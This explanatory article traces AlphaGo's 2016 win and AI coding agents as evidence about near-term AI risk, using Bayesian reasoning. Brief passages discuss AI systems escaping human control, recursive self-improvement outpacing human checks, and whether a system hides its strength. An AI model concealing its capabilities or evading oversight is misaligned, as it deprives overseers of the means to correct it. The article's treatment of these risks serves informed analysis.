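# How AI's victory at Go and its speeding up of software development shaped views on near-term AI risk

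## Why milestones in Go and programming are treated as evidence about AI risk

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Over the following decade AI systems learned to write software, and AI companies now use them to write much of the code for new AI systems. A milestone here is a task that AI performs for the first time at a stated level, such as beating a top Go professional. People who worry about severe harm from AI often cite Go and programming together. They reason that a field reaching such milestones is moving fast and may soon produce systems that people can misuse or fail to control.

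### Go, neural networks and AI that writes code

Go is a game for two players, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simple, but the number of possible games is enormous. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the AlphaGo team's paper, estimates that a player has about 250 legal moves a turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. A program that followed every line of play to its end would therefore have to examine roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences in Go, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess.

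No computer can search every possible game of chess or Go. Chess programs instead look some moves ahead and score the resulting position, for instance by adding up the value of the remaining pieces. Go has no comparably simple score, because all the stones are alike and the strength of a group may depend on what happens much later elsewhere on the board. Silver and colleagues noted that researchers had believed Go was too complex for this kind of scoring. AlphaGo combined search with scores from neural networks.

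A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning trains a system by assigning rewards to outcomes and making the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

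Language models are neural networks that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The text includes a lot of computer code, so the models learn to continue code as well as prose. Developers then refine them, partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this method as useful for mathematics and code. A program either passes its tests or fails them, much as a Go player either wins or loses. Unlike most human work, programming and Go therefore give the training process a clear signal of success that is easy to obtain.

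A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes code while a programmer directs each step. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps with little direction. It combines a language model with software that lets the model open files, run programs, read error messages and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, moved from assistants to agents. Its staff first copied short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents that could edit whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

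### What "near-term AI risk" means

Near-term AI risk here means severe harm that AI could cause within about ten years, either through misuse or through systems that people cannot control. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what dangers follow, uses the phrase similarly in its *Progress Report* (2025), which lists among its aims an industry-wide assessment of "near-term risk from loss of control".

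Other writers use "near-term risk" for harms that are already present. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed how researchers in AI ethics used "near-term" and found that they applied it to data privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. They thought the label was confusing because it mixes up how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. In their terms, the risk discussed here is close in time, extreme and uncertain, and much of it would come from systems more advanced than those in use when the forecasts were made. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI is improving but disagree about whether "near-term risk" deserves priority.

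### The argument in four steps

The reasoning from milestones to risk goes like this:

1. AI reached a milestone.
2. So progress in AI is fast.
3. So very capable AI may come soon.
4. So severe harm may come soon.

People seldom spell out this argument in full, and usually cite a chart or a result instead. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the best-known chart of this kind, which plots the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who said that many people first met the case for AI's importance through the chart. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, on the growth of computing power in AI training, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It says that even a reasonable potential for rapid gains made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use. In this version, even a modest chance of a very bad outcome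 is enough to justify preparation.

In either version, each "so" needs support of its own.

A milestone is evidence of fast AI progress only if it reflects a general improvement. Developers may instead have concentrated on that one task, or the task may suit their methods. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a useful check. It compared several measures and found a clear acceleration around the arrival in 2024 of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

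Predicting very capable AI from fast progress requires two more assumptions: that the trend will continue, and that it will extend to abilities beyond those already measured. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match with Lee, Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo's methods were fairly general but had produced a narrow system that played Go. Progress on general methods for building narrow systems need not bring much progress towards general systems. Much of that objection no longer applies to language models, because one model can write code, translate and answer questions in chemistry. As for whether the trend will last, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, a steady continuation and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Whether the measured trend carries over to ordinary work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are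 Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from benchmarks (standardised tests of AI) would suggest.

Milestones give the least support to the last step of the argument, from capable AI to severe harm. That step also depends on premises about misuse, control and safeguards, which capability results don't establish. Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, has access to a suitable system and can get past its safeguards. A biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the relevant capabilities are "not sufficient". The system must also have a propensity to use them against people's intentions, and much then depends on what the deployed system can access, what it has permission to do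 and how critical the surrounding infrastructure is. The same model could pose very different risks as a customer service chatbot and as an agent with free access to a data centre.

Researchers who ask experts about AI risk design their questions to reflect that the outcome depends on more than the technology. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe the harm from various AI risks would be by 2030 in two scenarios, one where companies and governments carry on with their existing practices and one where they add pragmatic mitigations.

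The chain also leaves out the possibility that severe harm might come before AI becomes much more capable. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, in a project meant to help defenders. An attacker with the same ability would not need further progress in AI to cause such harm. Whether defenders patch the flaws first again depends on people and institutions.

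### How much a milestone should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how far an observation should move someone's opinion. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives one hypothesis against another before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

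Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer win over a top Go professional by 2016 had a probability of 0.5 if AI progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the win should multiply anyone's odds of fast progress by 5. Someone who began with even odds should raise their probability of fast progress from 50% to about 83%. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 10 for fast progress should move to 1 to 2 and still think slow progress more likely.

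The ratio is hard to estimate. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo's largest version used far more hardware than any earlier Go program whose details he knew, and that DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on a problem that rival teams had tackled with one or two. He argued that anyone judging the pace of progress should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. In the example, that means asking how probable the win was *given* a project of that size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a project would have succeeded by 2016 with probability 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.6 if it is slow. The ratio then falls from 5 to 1.5, and even odds of fast progress become only 3 to 2, or 60%. If the project had been certain to win under both views, the ratio would be 1 and the victory would be no evidence for either.

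How much to subtract for extra hardware and funding depends on what "fast progress" means. The adjustment should be large if it means better algorithms, but if it means growing ability from any source, cheaper chips and richer sponsors are part of the progress, and subtracting them removes relevant evidence. Even after his discount, Brundage took AlphaGo as a sign that deep reinforcement learning improves with more hardware and data, and that concentrated expert effort can solve problems known for being difficult.

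Even a large likelihood ratio for the pace of progress may change an estimate of harm only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast progress would bring very capable AI within ten years with probability 0.4, and that such AI would then cause severe harm with probability 0.2. If the probability of fast progress was 50% before the Go match, the probability of harm by this route was 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. After the match, it rises to 6.7% with a likelihood ratio of 5, or 4.8% with a ratio of 1.5. Replacing the 0.2 with 0.02 or 0.6 would change the answer far more than any Go result could, and the new number would have to be defended on other grounds.

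The same arithmetic applies to arguments against near-term risk. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls for a "Bayesian update" against near-term catastrophe because after 60 years nobody had observed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. That absence is strong evidence against the view that the process would be under way by 2025, but very weak evidence against the view that it would start only once AI could program well. The observation is also dated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

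### Why coding is a different kind of milestone

The techniques used in a program that wins at Go may help people build the next AI system, though the program itself does not. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said the company's Gemini language models use some techniques from AlphaGo. Engineers still had to transfer those techniques to Gemini.

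Programming, unlike Go, is part of building AI. Developers need code to prepare data, train models and test them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents as an input to AI research, alongside data, human labour and computing power. An AI's skill at programming can therefore be both evidence that progress is fast and a cause of faster progress. A forecaster has to account for these separately, because the likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence.

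The resulting worry about safety is partly about time. Luisa Rodriguez, of the podcast and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If AI does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does an even larger share, leaving people less time to check each model before it helps to build another. This can become a runaway process only if the parts of the work that AI has not sped up don't cancel out the gains. Anthropic found that as its agents produced more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck, and it reported that its models still lagged well behind people in choosing which problems to work on. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took the growing share of AI-written code as a sign that the technology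 is helpful and saw no real cause for concern.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "recursive self-improvement." Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said in 2026 that it had not reached that point. OpenAI uses the term for AI speeding up the development of future AI, which can begin while people still direct the research.

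Programming also gets more attention from people who study risk because it is relevant and convenient to measure. In Daniel Filan's interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, a researcher at METR, gave three reasons for the organisation's focus on software. The catastrophes that most concern METR depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers put much of their effort into those areas, and a computer can check the answers. Rein accepted that the developers' focus limits what readers can conclude from the results, since AI may be much worse at work that developers have tried less hard to improve.

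## Computer Go and AlphaGo up to March 2016

Few people expected a computer to beat a top Go professional as early as 2016. In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, The New York Times printed a forecast that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes this forecast. By 2014 the usual guess had fallen to about ten more years, mostly because of one algorithm.

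### Monte Carlo tree search

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then climb from 1 dan to 7 dan, the top amateur rank. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. When players of different strength meet, the weaker one may place handicap stones on the board before the game starts. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for roughly one rank.

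Early Go programs followed the approach used in chess and scored positions with hand-written rules. Aske Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, rates GNU Go, a well-known program of this kind, at about 10 kyu, the level of a mid-level amateur.

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, took another route. Some researchers already judged Go positions by playing them out to the end many times with random moves and averaging the results. ("Monte Carlo" is the general name for methods that rely on random sampling.) Coulom combined these random games with tree search, which means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing their results. In its standard form, his method repeats four steps:

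1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in its tree. At each position it picks a move by a rule that favours those with good results so far and those it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. From there it plays moves for both sides, at random or by simple rules, until the game ends. This is a playout, or rollout.
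4. It then goes back along the path and updates the number of visits and wins recorded at every position.

Plaat says 1,000 to 10,000 repetitions are typical. The program then usually plays the move it has visited most rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate may come from a few lucky playouts.

The best-known rule for the first step is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári also published in 2006. It gives each move the score

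w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of playouts won after that move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and C is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term rewards success and the second rewards neglect. In an example from Plaat, the program has tried two moves once each, winning after move A and losing after move B. With C set to 1, A scores 1.83 and B scores 0.83, so the program tries A again. Even if A went on winning every playout, B would get a second chance after ten playouts in all, because B's bonus keeps rising while A's falls.

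Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, used a different rule with the same purpose. It divided its playouts among moves according to the chance that each was better than the current favourite. On a 9 by 9 board it got stronger with more computing time, winning 25% of its games against GNU Go with four minutes a game, 32% with eight minutes and 36% with sixteen. But Coulom doubted that the method would carry over to the full 19 by 19 board, where he wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable".

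He was wrong about that, and within a few years programs using his method had reached 2 to 3 dan on the full board. The main obstacle in Go had been writing rules for scoring positions, and his method didn't need them. Programs could also ignore most legal moves, as long as the playouts were reliable on average.

The new programs could beat professionals who gave them a large enough handicap. In 2012 Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya twice, with five stones and then with four. Crazy Stone won with four stones against Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in 2013 and against Norimoto Yoda, another 9-dan professional, in March 2014. According to the game record *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, Crazy Stone was ten points ahead on the board near the end of the game against Yoda, then gave up seven of them by playing inside its own territory, and still won by 2.5. That makes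 sense for a program that chooses moves by counting wins, regardless of the margin.

The handicap in these games stayed at four stones for three years, which suggests that progress had stalled. Plaat reports that programs did not get much beyond 4 or 5 dan despite a lot of work. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) described the gap between programs and the best human players as much smaller than before but still very wide.

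### The forecasts of 2014

After the game against Yoda, a reporter from Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Will Lockhart, who had directed a documentary about Go, said that people who knew the strength of professional players doubted computers would ever beat them on even terms. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces much of the Wired article.

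The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar date by extrapolation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of advanced AI, he wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. He estimated that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade if that rate continued.

AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap about nineteen months after Coulom gave his answer, and beat Lee Sedol five months after that. Coulom and Bostrom were both several years too late. Their forecasts were reasonable for the programs they knew, and perhaps even generous, given that the handicap was no longer falling. What they missed was a change of method. (Whether the win was early for the hardware and effort behind it is a separate question.)

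The Wired article also includes an older forecast that came closer to the actual date. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, gave much the same answer as Coulom, which would put the win at around 2017. But Hsu expected the win to come from chess-style search and did not think Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. Because he was wrong about the method, it is hard to give his reasoning much credit for the nearly correct date.

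Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (July 2014) were more hopeful, suggesting in *Go-bot, Go* that programs might finally master the game by using randomness. Alex Lamb, a reader who commented on the blog post, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. DeepMind would later use a similar approach, but Lamb did not expect it to match the best programs. Another reader thought it was hard to predict when programs would master Go because research on the game had so little money. Miles Brundage's later argument about the size of DeepMind's team also depended on this lack of funding.

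### Neural networks that predicted expert moves

Two papers in December 2014 were a clearer warning. Both described neural networks trained to predict the next move from a position in a game between strong players. The networks were convolutional, a type common in image recognition. They detect the same small patterns anywhere on the board and combine them layer by layer into larger ones.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reports a network that predicted the expert's move 41.1% of the time on one set of games and 44.4% on another, well above earlier results. The network consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego, a strong Monte Carlo program, while using a fraction of the playing time.

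Later that month Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55% accuracy, which they put on a par with a 6-dan human. Their network did no searching and played the move it rated most likely, yet it beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions for every move.

Monte Carlo programs and neural networks had different strengths, so a program that combined them was likely to be better than either. Anyone following the field could have worked this out more than a year before the match with Lee. Aja Huang and David Silver were among the researchers who wrote the second paper. Both were then at DeepMind and were later among the leaders of the AlphaGo project.

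The Wired article had given one reason to expect this approach to stall. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, had studied how well the stones in one part of the board predict a player's next move there. Moves became more predictable as players got stronger, but less predictable again near professional level. Harré guessed that the strongest players were responding to the rest of the board. A network that takes in the whole board can also use that information, so his finding was a smaller obstacle than it may have seemed.

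### How AlphaGo was trained

AlphaGo's main parts already existed. According to Plaat, its team improved them and found a way to make them work together. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain the design as a way to reduce an enormous search. A policy network narrows the search by suggesting which moves are worth considering, and a value network reduces its depth by estimating who will win from a given position.

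The team first trained the policy network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from some 160,000 human games. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* describe the players as ranked 5 dan or higher on KGS, an online Go server with an amateur ranking scale. AlphaGo therefore learned from good players, but mostly not from players of Lee's standard, although some accounts describe the games as between grandmasters. Training took three or four weeks, depending on the account, and used 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips suited to neural network arithmetic.

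The finished network predicted the human move 57% of the time. Silver and Hassabis compare this with an earlier record of 44%, but Maddison and colleagues had already reported 55%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the data differed, but most of the improvement in predicting human moves seems to have happened by the end of 2014. AlphaGo's later advantage over other programs must have come more from the rest of its design.

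Next came self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The team made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself for a day, in 10,000 batches of 128 games, or about 1.3 million games. The training rule was

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make the move more likely. The rule therefore makes all the winner's moves a little more likely, including the bad ones, and the loser's moves less likely. Over enough games, good moves become more likely than bad ones because they appear more often in wins.

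Shaheen, Badr and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* that the improved network beat the original one in 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program. Plaat reports that a network that had learned only from human moves won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The team then used the improved network to generate 30 million positions for training the value network, each from a different game of self-play, and recorded who won. The value network learned to predict the winner by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the result. The team used only one position per game because neighbouring positions are almost identical and share the same result. When they trained on whole games, the network memorised outcomes and did badly on new positions. This stage took a week on 50 GPUs.

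Silver and Hassabis stress that AlphaGo relied on general learning methods, not hand-written rules of play. That is broadly right, but its networks received 48 input features for each point on the board, and some of these encoded knowledge of Go, such as how many stones a move would capture or whether a ladder (a long forced chase) would succeed. AlphaGo Zero dropped most of this built-in knowledge in 2017.

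### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game AlphaGo ran a version of Monte Carlo tree search. For each move in a position it stored three numbers: the average value Q of the simulations that had passed through the move, the number of visits N, and the probability P that the policy network gave to the move. In each simulation it added a bonus u to each move's Q and chose the move with the highest total. The bonus followed the rule

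u ∝ P / (1 + N)

The bonus u is large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them. The search therefore mostly follows the policy network at first, and results count for more as they come in.

When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judged it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and a fast rollout played the game to its end with a result z of +1 or −1. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the formula for combining them:

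V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

AlphaGo set λ to 0.5, which gave the two equal weight.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AlphaGo is considering three moves and the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N).

| Move | Average value Q | Policy probability P | Visits N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

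A has the best average, but AlphaGo has already examined it nine times, so the next simulation goes to B. Suppose it reaches a position that the value network rates at 0.4, and the rollout ends in a loss. The combined value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. B's average over two visits falls to 0.075 and its bonus to 0.10, for a total of 0.175, so the following simulation goes to A. Neither simulation goes to C, which the policy network rates as unlikely.

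AlphaGo's actual rule also multiplied the bonus by a constant of 5, which Plaat calls high for a Go program, and by the square root of the total visits to the position. The bonus for a neglected move therefore grows as the search goes on, so a low probability from the policy network delays a move but does not rule it out.

The team found that the search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated people, than with the version improved by self-play, even though the self-play version was stronger. Their explanation was that people consider a range of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best move, which gives a search less to compare. Plaat finds this surprising and thinks it needs more study. The self-play version was still useful because it produced better training data for the value network.

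The rollouts used a third, much simpler policy based only on small patterns of stones. It predicted the human move just 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the main policy network took 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo could therefore play out a whole 150-move game in a tenth of the time the main network needed for one move.

Early versions of AlphaGo kept the balance between the value network and rollouts fixed throughout the game. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team later let the balance vary. The best setting relied more on the value network early in the game, when it evaluated the whole board better than rollouts did, and gave rollouts more weight towards the end, when few moves remained and they became accurate.

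### Hardware and tests against other programs

In 2015, AlphaGo could run on a single machine with 48 processor cores and 8 GPUs. A distributed version spread the search over many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, more than twenty times as many GPUs as the single machine. Plaat puts the gain from the larger system at around 200 points on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often each will win. A 200-point lead is substantial and means winning about 76% of games.

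According to DeepMind, AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second even on the large system, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue. AlphaGo used much more computation on each position because it had to run neural networks.

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against the strongest existing programs. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

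The handicap results are more informative than the near-perfect record because they can be compared with the programs' games against professionals. Crazy Stone had needed four stones to beat Ishida and Yoda, and AlphaGo could give Crazy Stone four stones and win three games in four. This suggests that AlphaGo was already playing at about professional level. The comparison is rough because a lead over programs of a similar design may not carry over to people, who may find weaknesses that those programs could not exploit.

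### The match against Fan Hui

In October 2015, DeepMind tested AlphaGo against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, in a private match at its London office. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap.

The two also played five informal games with less thinking time. Fan won two of these, so AlphaGo's overall record was 8–2. Headlines mostly gave the 5–0 score, but the informal games were evidence that a 2-dan professional could beat this version of AlphaGo, at least in faster games. Top players such as Lee were much stronger than Fan.

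DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when Nature published the AlphaGo paper. Aja Huang announced it on the Go programmers' mailing list the same day and wrote that the coming match with Lee would show whether a program was finally stronger than any human. One programmer asked whether AlphaGo would play on KGS and guessed that it must be 9 dan there, an amateur rank. The paper's rating was higher, at about 5 dan professional.

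AlphaGo improved a great deal between the two matches, partly because of new hardware. Plaat reports that the version that played Lee used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. According to Chen and colleagues, the new hardware made AlphaGo much stronger.

The team also improved AlphaGo by tuning its settings, such as the constant in the exploration bonus. Testing a single value of one setting took 1,000 games, which ran for 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. The team switched to a method that used the results so far to predict which combination of settings to try next, and played only 50 games for each. In two rounds of development before the Lee match, the tuned program won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the untuned version, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. With a better formula for dividing up its thinking time, the program won 66.5% of games against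 a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move.

Few outsiders could have known about this work. Anyone who judged AlphaGo in early 2016 by its published games was judging a program that DeepMind had since replaced.

### The match against Lee Sedol

Lee was a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, and Silver and Hassabis described him as the top player of the previous decade. When DeepMind announced the match he said, "I am confident that I can win." In February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, based on AlphaGo's games against Fan. On the day before the match, after hearing more about how AlphaGo worked, he was less sure of winning every game.

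AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours of thinking time per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo the fifth. Every game ended by resignation.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was strong evidence that it could compete with the best players, but weaker evidence that it was better than all of them. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. Its 2017 victory over Ke Jie, another of the world's top players, left much less doubt.

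The best-known moment of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players normally make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Some professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. The stone later proved well placed to support AlphaGo's position elsewhere on the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

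Silver later checked AlphaGo's rating of move 37 and said the program had put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 legal moves, so this estimate made the move about thirty times less likely than if it had been picked at random. The estimate came from a policy network trained on people's online games, and such networks are hard to check on very rare events. Nobody has measured how often professionals would play the move. But the estimate does show that AlphaGo was not copying people at that point. The policy network gave the move a low probability, and AlphaGo played it anyway because the simulations that followed it in the search turned out well.

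Move 37 therefore supports a limited claim about originality. AlphaGo found a strong move that it would not have found by imitating its human examples, but it did so in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, where it could test the move in simulation before playing it.

In the fourth game, the same design worked against AlphaGo. Lee had fallen behind, and on move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate dropped only around move 87. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had also given Lee's move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

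The selection rule suggests how this could happen. AlphaGo used its policy network to predict its opponent's moves as well as to suggest its own. When the network rated a reply as very unlikely, the search spent few simulations on it and might not follow it far enough to reveal the danger. AlphaGo could examine its own unusual moves before playing them. It examined Lee's move closely only after he had played it, and by then AlphaGo's position was hard to save. After several more weak moves, AlphaGo resigned.

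## What people concluded about AI risk after AlphaGo's win

Many AI researchers took AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as a sign that AI was progressing faster than they had expected, but they disagreed about whether this made AI more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from new technologies, interviewed several of them in March 2016. It also published longer pieces by Miles Brundage and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

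### Faster progress and fewer breakthroughs

After the first game, the computer scientist Bart Selman said that progress in AI was "clearly accelerating", as Conn reported in *The Human Dethroning Continues* (2016). One game could not show this, because detecting acceleration takes at least two measurements of the rate of progress. The reason he gave was that AlphaGo had combined deep learning with older search techniques, which is evidence that the combination works but little evidence of how fast the field was advancing.

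Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, linked the win to risk most directly. He told the news agency AFP that faster progress made the question of AI's long-term outcome "more urgent", and that keeping increasingly powerful systems under human control would require an entirely new research discipline. *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016) quoted him on the day AlphaGo won its third game.

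Russell's inference depends on how long the safety research will take and how much time is left. Suppose the research needs 20 years. If the match cuts the time until very capable AI from 50 years to 40, there is still plenty of time, but if it cuts the time from 25 years to 15, the research will finish too late. No one could tell from the match which case they were in.

Later in March, Russell said AlphaGo's design contained nothing radically new. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, traced its tree search to a 1913 proposal for chess, its neural networks to the 1940s and its reinforcement learning to the 1950s. Researchers had expected Go to require a way of breaking the board into parts and recombining the analysis, as human players do, but AlphaGo won without it. Russell had hoped Go would lead to such a method because he thought AI would have to deal with the real world in a similar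 way. For him, the match showed that existing methods were stronger than he had thought, but it did not produce the advance he considered most relevant outside games.

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of FLI, emphasised the first of these points. If combining existing components was enough for Go, she said, fewer new breakthroughs might remain before general AI, meaning AI that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. The reasoning is sound within limits. Experts wrongly thought Go needed a new idea, so they may be wrong about other hard problems too. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games, so experts could have been wrong about Go for reasons that don't apply to problems without those advantages.

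Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, rejected a stronger claim, made in a post on the technology site Slashdot, that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. He called it "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. He argued that people and animals do most of their learning unsupervised, from experience without labelled answers. His argument doesn't contradict Krakovna's claim, since the number of missing breakthroughs can fall without reaching zero. LeCun was right that learning from unlabelled data is important, and developers now begin training language models this way.

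LeCun also asked, in a post that Netimperative (2016) reproduced, whether AlphaGo could have succeeded without studying human games. Within two years, AlphaGo Zero had done so by learning from self-play alone.

### Yudkowsky's comments during the match

On 27 January, before the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote on Facebook that day that the win was a sign that little time might remain before advanced AI. He had not seen Deep Blue's victory at chess as such a sign. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to program.

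Yudkowsky wrote his longest comments after the second game and posted them as AlphaGo was winning the third. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) noted that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so a position could look balanced to professionals while Lee's chances were shrinking. He thought this illustrated a danger with more powerful systems, which is that people opposed to something smarter than themselves may not know they are losing until the end. He added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, because it appeared to play as if its opponent were another copy of AlphaGo.

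Yudkowsky also mocked the idea that professionals could spot AlphaGo's mistakes. He argued that if an expert preferred another move, people should conclude that the expert was wrong. In a note added to the post, he acknowledged that the fourth game had refuted this argument for AlphaGo, though it still held for the best chess programs. He now thought there might be a wider range than he had assumed in which a machine is mostly superhuman but has flaws that people can find and exploit, and he called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs".

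The match was only slightly better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that AI passes quickly through the human range. Early in the first game, he had tweeted that the most surprising result would be a 3–2 score for either side. The 4–1 score fits, but two equally strong players would also avoid a 3–2 result 37.5% of the time. A score other than 3–2 was therefore at most 2.7 times as probable if the match was bound to be one-sided as it was if the players were equal. Yudkowsky joked that AlphaGo had been level with the best humans for "a week in late January", but Lee still won a game in March, and Fan had won two informal games the previous October.

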